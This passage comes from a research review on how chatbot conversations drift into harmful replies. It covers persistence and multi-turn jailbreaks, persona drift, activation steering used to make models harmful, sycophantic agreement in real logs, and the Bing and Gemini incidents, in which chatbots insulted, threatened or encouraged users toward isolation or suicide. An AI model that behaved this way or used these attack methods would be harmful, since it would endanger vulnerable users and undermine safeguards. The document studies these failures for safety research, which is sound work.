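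|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of safe replies fell by 39 to 57 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, then by another 16 to 23 points over the next 45. A six-turn test would therefore have shown most of the decline.

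Salmani and Lewis generated two alternatives for every message up to depth 11 and followed every branch, which gave 2,048 paths. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. Following every branch is impossible at depth 101, so there they ran 2,500 separate conversations without branches for each model and request.

The first-reply figures are less certain than the others because each is based on only 20 replies, two alternatives in each of ten repetitions. A model that gave an unsafe first reply 10% of the time would still have a 12% chance of scoring 100% safe. This uncertainty is much too small to explain the later decline.

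These percentages describe the replies at one point in the conversation, so they aren't attack success rates. If only 15% of Gemma's replies were safe at depth 101, at least 85% of those conversations had contained an unsafe reply by then. The true figure may be higher, because the simulated user carried on after getting an unsafe reply, and a later reply could be safe.

The simulated user's messages became safer on the whole while the model's replies became less safe. In the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, by contrast, both sides became more offensive. A rise in openly harmful messages therefore can't fully explain the decline in the simulated conversations. Salmani and Lewis leave open whether the number of turns is itself a cause, because a message that looks safe to a classifier may still refer back to the original request.

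Two requests are too few to estimate how models respond to persistence in general. The rates also can't be used to rank the models, because each model faced a copy of itself, and a more capable model would have been a more capable attacker. The study used only one judge. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that a hostile history could affect how a classifier scores a reply, which would make late replies look worse than they are.

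The experiment does not show whether persistence would work as well on a request for insults, because neither request was for toxic text and Llama Guard detects harm in general, not just toxicity.

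## Ordinary conversations that turn harmful without steering

Most people who talk to a chatbot want something harmless, such as company or help with an essay, but some of these conversations still end in a harmful reply. Red teams find them hard to study because their testers set out to get harmful replies, and a tester who keeps talking until the model insults her has steered the conversation. Researchers therefore either have a second model play a user with no harmful aim or look through real conversations.

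### Simulated users and real logs

A simulated user costs little to run and can hold hundreds of conversations on any subject, but it doesn't behave much like a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and lacked realistic frustration. The systems under test succeeded more often with simulators than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users brought out different failures than real users did.

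Both studies measured success at practical tasks such as retail requests, not how much simulation distorts the rate of harmful replies. Simulated users' lack of frustration still matters here, since an irritated user seems more likely than a patient one to provoke a hostile reply. Simulation also reintroduces steering, because somebody has to write the simulated user's instructions. If they describe a lonely man who gradually gives up on his friends, the researcher has chosen where the conversation will go.

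Real logs avoid that problem, but few researchers can get them, and they don't record what the user wanted. Harmful replies are also rare enough to be hard to count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the difficulty to testing for a rare disease. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

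### How to measure drift from the assistant character

The most detailed simulation is the work on persona drift by Lu and colleagues. They measured drift from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They worked with three open-weight chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and built what they call the assistant axis for each one:

1. They drew up 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, ghost and oracle, with five instructions for playing each role. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently.
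2. The model answered every question under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. It also gave 1,200 answers as its normal self.
3. Another model checked which answers were in character. The team discarded roles with too few good answers and averaged the activations over the rest, to get one long list of numbers for each role.
4. They averaged these lists over all the roles that the model had fully adopted, and subtracted the result from the average for its normal answers.

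If $\bar a_0$ is the average for normal answers, and $\bar a_k$ is the average for role $k$ out of $K$ roles, the axis $v$ and the position of a reply with average activations $a$ are

$$v = \bar a_0 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar a_k, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If normal answers average (3, 1) and the roles average (1, 2), the axis is (2, −1). The average normal answer then has a position of about 2.2, and the average role has a position of 0. A reply at (2, 1) has a position of about 1.3, which is 60% of the way from the average role to the average normal answer.

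The team had two reasons to think that this line describes something the model uses. When they looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without specifying which end was the assistant, they got nearly the same line. Pushing the model's activations along the line also changed its behaviour. Qwen normally gives its own name when told to act as a debugger, but when pushed away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as a human software developer with a name and a career. Pushing towards the assistant end made persona jailbreaks less effective.

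### Which conversations moved the models

Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations in four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical talk about AI. For each domain they invented five users with 20 topics each, which makes 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 each played the user with three target models, so the full design comes to 3,600 conversations. People read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

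The models drifted only slightly from their normal position in coding and writing conversations, but much further in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened with all three target models and all three simulated users, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain it.

To find out which messages were responsible, the team converted each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and tried to predict the model's position from the embedding of the message it was answering. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the reply ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change in position since the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10).

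The model tended to be near the assistant end when users asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits. It tended to be far from that end after users disclosed distress, asked for a particular literary voice or pressed it to describe its own experience. One simulated user, for example, said her hands had shaken badly in a pottery class.

These results suggest that the model mostly follows the user's latest message, although the word "drift" implies that each reply carries it a little further. One of the paper's case studies fits this reading. After a persona jailbreak had moved Qwen away from its normal position, a series of practical questions brought it back, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

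The regression has two limitations. It pooled all four domains, so part of its success may come from differences between, say, a coding question and a confession, which reveal little about what happens within one conversation. The user's latest message also depends on what the model said earlier. If a warm reply encourages the user to disclose more, it affects the model's next reply through what the user discloses.

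Fifteen turns may also be too few to show what happens in coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from ten organisations on very long coding sessions, the main one with 9,643 steps, and found substantial drift in some of them. The drift mainly affected how the models presented their identity and the register they wrote in. Replacing the earlier part of the session with a summary didn't reliably undo it. The drift was not harmful output, but it means that coding is not a safe subject at every length.

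### From drift to harm

A model that drifts from its assistant character may take on a harmless role, such as a pirate or a poet, or a harmful one, such as an abuser, so drift is not harmful in itself. Lu and colleagues tested the connection between drift and harm with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model received a role and answered an unrelated question. In the second, it received one of 440 openly harmful questions, such as how to run a ransomware attack. The team combined 275 roles with ten opening questions to make 2,750 first turns, and tried every harmful question after each one.

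The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered the harmful questions. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. The role also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, though both are about equally far from the assistant.

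This is decent evidence that leaving the assistant character makes harm possible, but it isn't evidence that the simulated therapy conversations led to harm, because the team used role instructions to move the model away from that character and then asked openly harmful questions. In a therapy-like conversation, no one has told the model to be a demon, and a distressed user may never make a request that calls for a refusal.

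The harmful endings come from the paper's staged case studies. In one, the user tells Qwen about a trauma they are afraid to discuss with anyone else. Qwen presents itself as a companion who will always be there, approves of a plan to go off-grid, and promises never to ask the user to seek other company. In another, Llama begins with cautious remarks about its role as an assistant but ends by endorsing the user's wish to leave the world behind, without recognising that the user may be suicidal.

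In both conversations, the model's position moved away from the assistant end as its replies got worse. When the team replayed the same user messages while keeping the activations within their normal range, the models no longer encouraged isolation or suicide, so the internal shift probably contributed to these replies. But the conversations were staged, so they don't show how often such replies occur. The models tested were also much less capable than the leading ones, and none of them reasoned step by step before answering, as many current models do.

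### Models altered to cause harm

Real conversations may take months to go wrong, so Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, altered models to behave badly from the start. They collected activations from answers that showed a harmful trait strongly and answers that didn't, took the difference, and added it to the model's activations while it wrote. Engineers call this technique activation steering, which is different from a user steering a conversation.

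They did this for up to eight traits at once, including minimising distress, reinforcing paranoia and romanticising the user's attachment to the AI. Adding so many changes can turn a model's output into nonsense, so they kept only the part of each change that fell within the model's usual range of activity.

They tested the altered models on about 2,000 single messages related to mental health and on 112 conversations of 20 turns. Fifty of the conversations involved no crisis, and the others dealt with problems such as suicidal thoughts, acute anxiety and drug withdrawal. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The table shows average scores for the unaltered models and for the milder of two altered versions.

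| Model | Unaltered, single message | Unaltered, 20 turns | Altered, single message | Altered, 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The stronger version scored lower still, between 1.8 and 2.3 over 20 turns, but its replies were also less coherent.

Chia and colleagues conclude that harm accumulates over a conversation, because the altered models got worse after the second turn. The models' earlier bad replies may well have encouraged later ones. But each turn was the next sentence of a single message that someone had already written, so the simulated user never reacted to anything the model said. The test therefore leaves out how a user and a model influence each other, which could make a real conversation go wrong.

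The unaltered models are more informative about ordinary use. Their scores stayed high through all 20 turns, so extra turns about a crisis were not enough to make them harmful. This result doesn't contradict the case studies by Lu and colleagues, in which the user became more attached or more withdrawn as the model encouraged it.

The altered models also did well on a standard test of 520 openly harmful requests. They gave unsafe answers to between 0.19% and 1.35% of them, compared with 5.38% for the unaltered Llama. A developer who ran only that test would have judged the altered Llama safer.

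The study measures poor support for people in distress, not toxicity. Chia and colleagues started from a list of harmful traits that includes a category for escalating aggression, but they didn't use that category.

### Bing in 2023 and Gemini in 2024

Two well-known incidents involved abuse. In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers. Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter for the Associated Press, was one of the people it insulted. It called him ugly, short and overweight, among other things. In *Is Bing too belligerent?*, he warned that the chatbot might insult users' looks, threaten their reputations or compare them to Hitler.

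O'Brien had provoked the chatbot a little. In a radio interview carried by WFAE (2023), NPR reported that the hostility began only after he asked whether Microsoft should shut the chatbot down. As a reporter testing a product, he was also not quite an ordinary user. The case is close to a steered conversation, although asking about a shutdown is very different from asking for insults.

Other testers saw behavior closer to the harmful attachment in the case studies. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) describes how the chatbot told Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* that it was in love with him and that he didn't really love his wife. Roose changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him sensible advice for one reply, but the earlier conversation still influenced it, and it went back to declaring its love.

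In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could draw replies outside the tone it had designed. It explained that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. The second explanation puts part of the responsibility on users, and Microsoft added that such replies took a lot of prompting.

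Microsoft then limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day. Most testers could work within these limits, since the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Five turns was also well below the 15 questions at which the trouble had appeared. But the limit blocked every long conversation to prevent a few bad ones, and many testers asked Microsoft to bring back longer chats. Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* that internal testing wouldn't typically have produced such long and intricate sessions.

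The Gemini incident of November 2024 looks much less like provocation. Vidhay Reddy, a student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot for homework about the problems of ageing adults. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, the chatbot told him that he was a burden on society and asked him to die. Windows Central's *You are a stain on the universe. Please die* linked to the full conversation and described his earlier questions as pretty basic.

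Google called the reply nonsensical, said it broke the company's policies and took action to prevent similar ones. Some people online suspected Reddy had manipulated the chatbot, which he denied. If he was telling the truth, this is the clearest public case of direct abuse in a conversation that nobody steered. It doesn't resemble drift, though, because the reports describe no gradual slide towards hostility. The last question might have drawn the same reply without the earlier turns.

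### What companies have said about long conversations

Two and a half years after Microsoft limited the number of turns, OpenAI described a similar weakness in ChatGPT, a much more widely used product. *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) says that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly refers a user to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how often this happens.

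Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It had deliberately chosen difficult cases, as it later did when testing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also set the standard for the replies, and clinicians who rated model replies for the company agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that further changes improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gives no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 30% to 45%. A rate of 95% couldn't rise by 50%, so the new test must have differed from the earlier one and may have been harder. OpenAI has also begun to simulate extended conversations about mental health, according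 to its *Update on mental health related work*, which again raises the question of how closely a simulated user resembles a person in distress.

### Rates in real conversations

In the public logs of ChatGPT conversations in *WildChat* (2024), at least one of two classifiers flagged 6.58% of the chatbot's replies and 10.46% of users' messages as toxic. The reply figure doesn't show how often an ordinary user encounters abuse. It includes replies to people who wanted toxic text, some of whom were using jailbreaks. It also counts a reply if either classifier flagged it, which catches more toxicity but includes the false alarms of both. *WildChat* also reports more toxicity in its own logs than in the other chat datasets it examined.

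*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying harm that arises without steering. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, first removing those in which the user showed malicious intent. Claude models then rated how far each remaining conversation could distort the user's beliefs or replace the user's own moral judgements or value-based decisions. The researchers saw only ratings and summaries, not the raw conversations.

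Roughly 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) showed a severe potential to distort beliefs, usually because the model agreed too readily with what the user already believed. In one group of conversations, it repeatedly agreed that the user was the target of a conspiracy and treated technical glitches as proof. Most of the patterns the team found escalated as the conversation went on.

The rate depended strongly on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% for software development. This result, from a different model and real users, matches the contrast that Lu and colleagues found between emotional talk and coding. The 8% and 0.076% figures from Sharma and colleagues aren't directly comparable, because the 0.076% includes only severe cases of one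 problem. Both figures measure potential, but the team also found signs that a user had actually adopted or acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. It regards that as a lower bound because many users would never come back to mention it.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the worst cases, using 391,562 messages from 19 people whose use of chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had harmed them psychologically. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained flattery or excessive agreement. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as otherwise to express it back within the next three messages. A user and a chatbot can evidently reinforce each other's behavior without deliberate steering.

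The chatbots responded inconsistently to users in crisis. Moore and colleagues confirmed by hand that 69 messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of their replies to these messages and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, they discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. (One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which may be the discouragement figure misplaced.) All these rates come from people selected because something had gone wrong, so they describe how harmful conversations unfold, not how common they are.

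### Why insults are probably the rarer outcome

When nobody steers the conversation, insults and threats are probably much rarer than harmful agreement or encouragement, although no study has counted both in the same conversations. Moore and colleagues labelled messages with 28 codes, none of which covers hostility towards the user, and Sharma and colleagues didn't count insults either. The evidence that insults and threats are rare is mostly that few cases have come to light. A Microsoft executive told NPR that Bing's strange conversations were a handful among a million tester previews. He had good reason to play them down, but even a hundred times as many would be fewer than the 760 severe cases per million conversations that Sharma and colleagues found for distorted beliefs alone.

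Hostile replies should also get more publicity than harmful agreement. If a chatbot tells a user to die, the user will probably tell somebody, and a newspaper will probably print the story. But users tend to like harmful agreement. In separate feedback data, Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. If hostile replies were nearly as common as harmful agreement, we would expect to have heard of many more of them.

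When a model agrees with a user, its reply can contain abuse of someone outside the conversation. In the Claude conversations, the model sometimes called a user's partner or relative toxic, narcissistic or abusive after hearing only the user's side. Distorted beliefs were most often about other people's thoughts and motives. The label may well be accurate, and a person leaving a violent partner may need to hear it. When it is wrong, neither the user nor the target is likely to report it, because the user welcomes the insult and the target never sees it.

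## Whether the routes differ in cause or only in form

A conversation that turns toxic at its thirtieth reply could have the same cause as a single question that draws an insult. If every reply carries a small risk, thirty replies carry more risk than one. Or the user's thirtieth message may be one that would have drawn an insult at any point. A third possibility is that the earlier conversation changed what the model is likely to write next. Only this third explanation would make a long conversation dangerous in a way that separate prompts aren't.

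### Repeated chances

If each reply has the same independent probability $p$ of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic reply in $n$ replies is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each reply independently has a 0.2% chance of failing, a conversation of 50 replies has about a 9.5% chance of at least one failure. That is almost 48 times the chance for a single reply, even though the fiftieth reply is no riskier than the first.

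Chance alone would produce many conversations in which the first failure comes after an acceptable opening reply. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, draws on ChatGPT conversations of this kind from the WildChat logs, none longer than five turns, in which a later reply broke one of the test's requirements. If every reply had a 5% risk of failure, 5% of five-turn conversations would fail at the first reply and about 18% would fail only later.

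Rates per conversation are ambiguous in the same way. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chats from several platforms, reports toxic model replies in 3.0% to 5.8% of conversations, depending on the classifier. A rate of 5% could mean a 5% risk in chats with one reply, or a 1% risk per reply in chats with five replies.

A better test is to follow the risk from turn to turn. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which studies how long a model keeps to a correct answer under pressure, uses a formula that allows the risk to change. If $h_u$ is the risk of a first failure at turn $u$, given that nothing has gone wrong before, the chance of getting through $t$ turns is

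$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}(1-h_u)$$

Under repeated chances, $h_u$ stays constant. If some conversations are riskier than others, $h_u$ should fall, because the risky ones fail early and drop out of the count. For example, if half of all conversations have a 1% risk per reply and the other half 0.1%, the average risk is 0.55% at the first reply but only about 0.36% after 100 clean replies. A rising $h_u$ would therefore be good evidence that later turns are themselves riskier.

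The share of conversations still safe after each turn matters, not just the share at the end. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) plots this share for models that handle images as well as text. On some of its test sets, the share for untreated models fell below half within ten turns. A constant risk of 6.7% per turn would also leave half of the conversations safe after ten turns, but 71% would still be safe after five.

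In steered conversations, the risk of a bad reply isn't constant. Bad replies became more common as conversations went on, both in Salmani and Lewis's simulations and in Xu and colleagues' conversations with crowdworkers. Repeated chances at a constant risk can't produce either result.

A rare, independent failure is harder to rule out in ordinary conversations. The unaltered models that Chia and colleagues tested held up through all 20 turns, and the Gemini chatbot's threat to a student seems to have come suddenly. The threat is consistent with such a failure, but a single incident can't establish it.

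### Earlier replies as evidence

A pretrained model has to infer what kind of text it has been given to predict how that text will continue. A transcript with two sneering replies is more likely to be a quarrel than a help desk session, so its third reply is likely to be sneering too. If chat training leaves some of this tendency in place, each hostile exchange makes the next one more likely.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the text is a hostile exchange and $F$ that it is a friendly one. Each new exchange $x$ changes the odds between them:

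$$\frac{P(H \mid x)}{P(F \mid x)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(x \mid H)}{P(x \mid F)}$$

Suppose that the odds start at 1 to 99, and that each slightly curt exchange is three times as likely in a hostile text as in a friendly one. (The numbers are invented.)

| Curt exchanges so far | Odds of a hostile text | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8.3% |
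| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21.4% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45.0% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71.1% |
| 6 | 729 to 99 | 88.0% |

Every exchange carries the same weight, but the probability barely moves at first and then climbs steeply. A user could easily mistake this for a sudden change of mood. A friendly exchange with the opposite ratio would undo one step, which would fit the case in which practical questions brought Qwen back towards its normal character after a jailbreak.

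Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a model of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They filled its context with up to 128 question-and-answer exchanges in which the assistant agreed or disagreed with statements as a given character would. Three of the five characters were harmful: a psychopath, a narcissist and a Machiavellian schemer. The chance that Llama would answer the next question in character followed an S-shaped curve. Their formula predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98.

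In their fitted curves, unlike in the table, each further exchange adds less evidence than the one before. If the evidence grew with the square root of the number of exchanges, for instance, the invented example would need 18 exchanges instead of five to pass 50%.

The same formula applies to activation steering, which in effect changes the starting odds. If steering changed them from 1:99 to 1:9, three curt exchanges would raise the probability to 75% instead of 21%. This may be why the models that Chia and colleagues altered got worse over a conversation while the unaltered ones didn't.

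Bigelow and colleagues show that a model can accumulate evidence about a character, but they wrote the evidence themselves and made all of it point the same way. A real conversation about a flatmate's dishes is much less consistent. The answers were also a plain yes or no, so nothing in the experiment was toxic in its wording.

### Do a model's own mistakes breed more mistakes?

The best experiment on this question uses arithmetic. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total over many turns. If repeated chances to fail were the only cause of errors, a model would get each step right with a constant probability $q$, and $t$ steps right in a row with probability $q^t$. But the accuracy of individual turns fell as the task went on.

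To find out why, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, any decline by turn 100 had to come from length. Smaller models did decline, but those with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. When the team added errors to the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even in the largest models, which showed that models made more mistakes because they could see mistakes that looked like their own.

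Earlier errors did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training for correct results weakens the model's tendency to continue a pattern, or that the model works out each answer afresh because its earlier reasoning is no longer in its context.

If toxicity worked in the same way, current reasoning models would be fairly safe from accumulation. But GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, and its replies still became less safe over Salmani and Lewis's long conversations. Either reasoning protects less against a persistent user than against a wrong sum, or that decline had another cause. Safety training also directly targets insults, unlike wrong sums, so a model that sees an insult in its history might apologise instead of repeating it.

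Two studies of other tasks also edited the conversation history. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested six models on questions about videos, with the details spread over several turns. Deleting the model's earlier replies raised accuracy by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points, and wrong earlier replies biased later answers. Restating the question in the last turn also raised accuracy by 1.6 to 11.7 points, so the earlier replies were only part of the problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changed one reply at a time and replayed the recorded user messages to find which replies affect what comes later.

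A user who steers a model toward toxic output over a conversation may not need the model's replies. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *One-Shot is Enough* that such conversations can remain as effective when condensed into one message.

### The latest message

If only the content of the messages matters, the last message of a conversation should draw an equally harmful reply when sent in a new one. Some evidence supports this. Lu and colleagues could largely predict a model's position on the assistant axis from the message it was answering. Kour and colleagues drew slightly more harmful replies with revised single messages than with ordinary conversations of the same length.

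The main evidence against it is Salmani and Lewis's finding that replies got worse while the user's messages grew milder. But a message's content is hard to determine once it refers to earlier messages. A classifier would score "and his wife?" as harmless both in a new conversation, where it means nothing, and after a long rant about a colleague, where it invites an insult.

This also limits what we can learn by deleting the conversation history. If the model then stops producing insults, the reason may be that the hostile exchange is gone, or just that the remaining text doesn't show whose wife the user means. Replacing the earlier replies with polite ones on the same subject would avoid the problem.

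### One full request or several smaller ones

The largest reported gap in harmful output between single messages and conversations comes from *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026), which presents the HarmAmp benchmark. For 132 malicious goals, the paper compares putting the whole goal in one request with having the model Qwen3-14B play a user who works towards it step by step. The classifier WildGuard judged whether the target model had produced anything harmful. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows the chance of at least one harmful response in four independent attempts at the single-request rate. Four was chosen because the conversation plans average about four steps.

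| Target model | One full request | Several turns | Four independent attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% | 34% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 14.39% | 0% |

More attempts at the same request can't explain these gaps. GPT-5-mini's measured failure rate of zero is uncertain, because a model with a true rate of 2% would have a 7% chance of passing all 132 requests. But even at 2%, four attempts per request would raise the failure rate to only about 8%.

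The comparison doesn't show that accumulation caused the whole difference, because the two conditions differ in much more than the number of turns. The single request states the harmful goal openly. The separate steps ask for parts of it, such as a profile of a person or a fictional character, and a model might provide many of these in a new conversation. Guo and colleagues didn't send each step on its own, which would have helped separate the effect of content from that of accumulation. Their simulated user also read each reply before writing the next message, so it could adapt in a way that isn't possible with a single request.

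The choice of goals also favoured conversations, because Guo and colleagues kept only goals that naturally break into at least three stages. They rewrote 242 of the 432 malicious scenarios in the full benchmark while building it. Requiring several stages makes sense for studying how a model could help someone run a phishing campaign, but an insult needs only one. The scores cover harmful output in 12 categories, so they don't show whether abuse would become easier to obtain in the same way.

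Search budgets confound such comparisons more generally. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that limits on turns and retries changed the ranking of attacks.

### Whether the routes meet inside the model

The routes could begin differently and still end in the same internal process. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for such a process by removing parts of Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They collected harmful replies from versions of the models that no longer refused, then estimated how much each parameter contributed to them. For a parameter with value $W$, the score is

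$$I = W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

where $L$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the harmful reply. Setting the parameter to zero changes $L$ by roughly $-I$. If $W$ is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, the score is −0.1, and removing the parameter raises $L$ by about 0.1. This makes the harmful reply about 10% less likely. The team selected the parameters with the most negative scores, spared any that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero.

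The team needed to remove only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in the Llama model. Harmful output then dropped sharply even when the team prevented the models from refusing, and many replies to harmful requests became gibberish. Across five additional kinds of attack, the average harmfulness score fell by 31.8% to 99.5%, depending on the attack and the model. The models mostly kept their general abilities, though they followed instructions less well and refused too much.

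The parameters were largely shared between subjects. When the team chose them using only examples about malware, the models also produced much less hate speech, which didn't happen with random parameters of similar size. This result is the most relevant to toxicity because it suggests that a model writes hate speech and malware partly with the same parameters.

Parameters shared between subjects may not be shared between routes, and every test request was openly harmful, even if an attack disguised it. Orgad and colleagues also varied the amount of harmful dialogue before the request, which is closer to a conversation. As the amount grew, the pruned Qwen models stayed nearly as safe, but the pruned Llama became much more harmful. With the longest history, pruning lowered Llama's score by only 43.8%, compared with more than 90% for both Qwen models. At least in Llama, a harmful context seems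 able to work through parameters that the pruning missed.

Their work on emergent misalignment is a further reason to doubt that the routes share a single mechanism. In emergent misalignment, training a model on narrow bad material, such as reckless financial advice, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated, innocent questions. Removing the parameters for harmful replies did not prevent this, but removing a different small set reduced it. Nobody in these tests asked for anything harmful, so the fault resembles the route through harmless-looking prompts more than the route through open requests, though only loosely, because ordinary chatbots have had no such training.

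The team claims that the parameters are necessary for much of the harmful output, but not that they are sufficient. A model with only these parameters could not write at all. The separation from ordinary abilities was also much clearer in models with safety training than in pretrained ones. The finding therefore does little to explain toxic output from GPT-2 or the pretrained Llama that ASTPrompter attacked, and much of the evidence on harmless-looking prompts comes from these models.

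*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* examines steered conversations directly. Its data come from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three automated attack methods, with 20 attempts of up to ten turns at each goal. For each set of conversations, the average activations for harmless goals are subtracted from those for harmful ones, which gives a direction that represents harmfulness. The paper compares four versions of the input:

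- the full conversation
- the latest message alone
- the plain harmful goal after a series of harmless filler turns
- the full conversation compressed into a single message.

Compressing the conversation generally made harmfulness harder to detect, and so did removing the earlier turns. The models therefore use earlier turns when they represent a conversation as harmful, which is evidence that content is not the whole explanation.

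The paper also computes a direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones, and it is only weakly aligned with the harmfulness direction. The attacks don't seem to work by hiding the harm from the model, since the sign of harm grows clearer as the conversation goes on and the model may comply anyway. Orgad and colleagues found a similar separation between recognising harm and refusing when they pruned models. Once the team got past the refusals, the pruned models could still recognise a harmful request and explain the danger.

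The *Geometry* study made no interventions, so the directions it found may accompany compliance without causing it. The harmfulness directions for the three attack methods had only low to moderate similarity, which suggests that even steered conversations don't all follow the same internal path.

Overtly harmful prompts and steered conversations probably share a final step, in which the model detects the harm but doesn't refuse. I wouldn't extend this reading of the two studies to all four routes, because an innocent question about an egg contains no harm to detect, and neither study tested a prompt like that.

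### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The simplest way to test whether repeated chances explain the toxicity is to take recorded conversations that ended in a toxic reply and regenerate the final reply many times. If the original reply had only a 0.2% chance of being toxic, about 2 in 1,000 new replies should be toxic. A much higher rate would mean that something in the conversation had raised the risk.

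To find out whether the history or the last message causes the toxic reply, a researcher could vary the two separately. The history would be either the recorded one or a version of the same length in which the model's replies, and any hostile remarks by the user, are civil. The last message would be either the recorded one or a mild one on the same subject. The table gives invented results for each explanation, in toxic replies per 1,000, assuming that explanation is entirely right.

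| History | Last message | Repeated chances | Content | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | Mild | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Civil | Recorded | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Recorded | Mild | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Recorded | Recorded | 2 | 20 | 20 |

Real results would probably be mixed. If toxic replies became common only when the recorded history and message appeared together, the message would depend on its context, as "and his wife?" does. Changing only the model's earlier replies would then show whether the model was following its own example or the user's.

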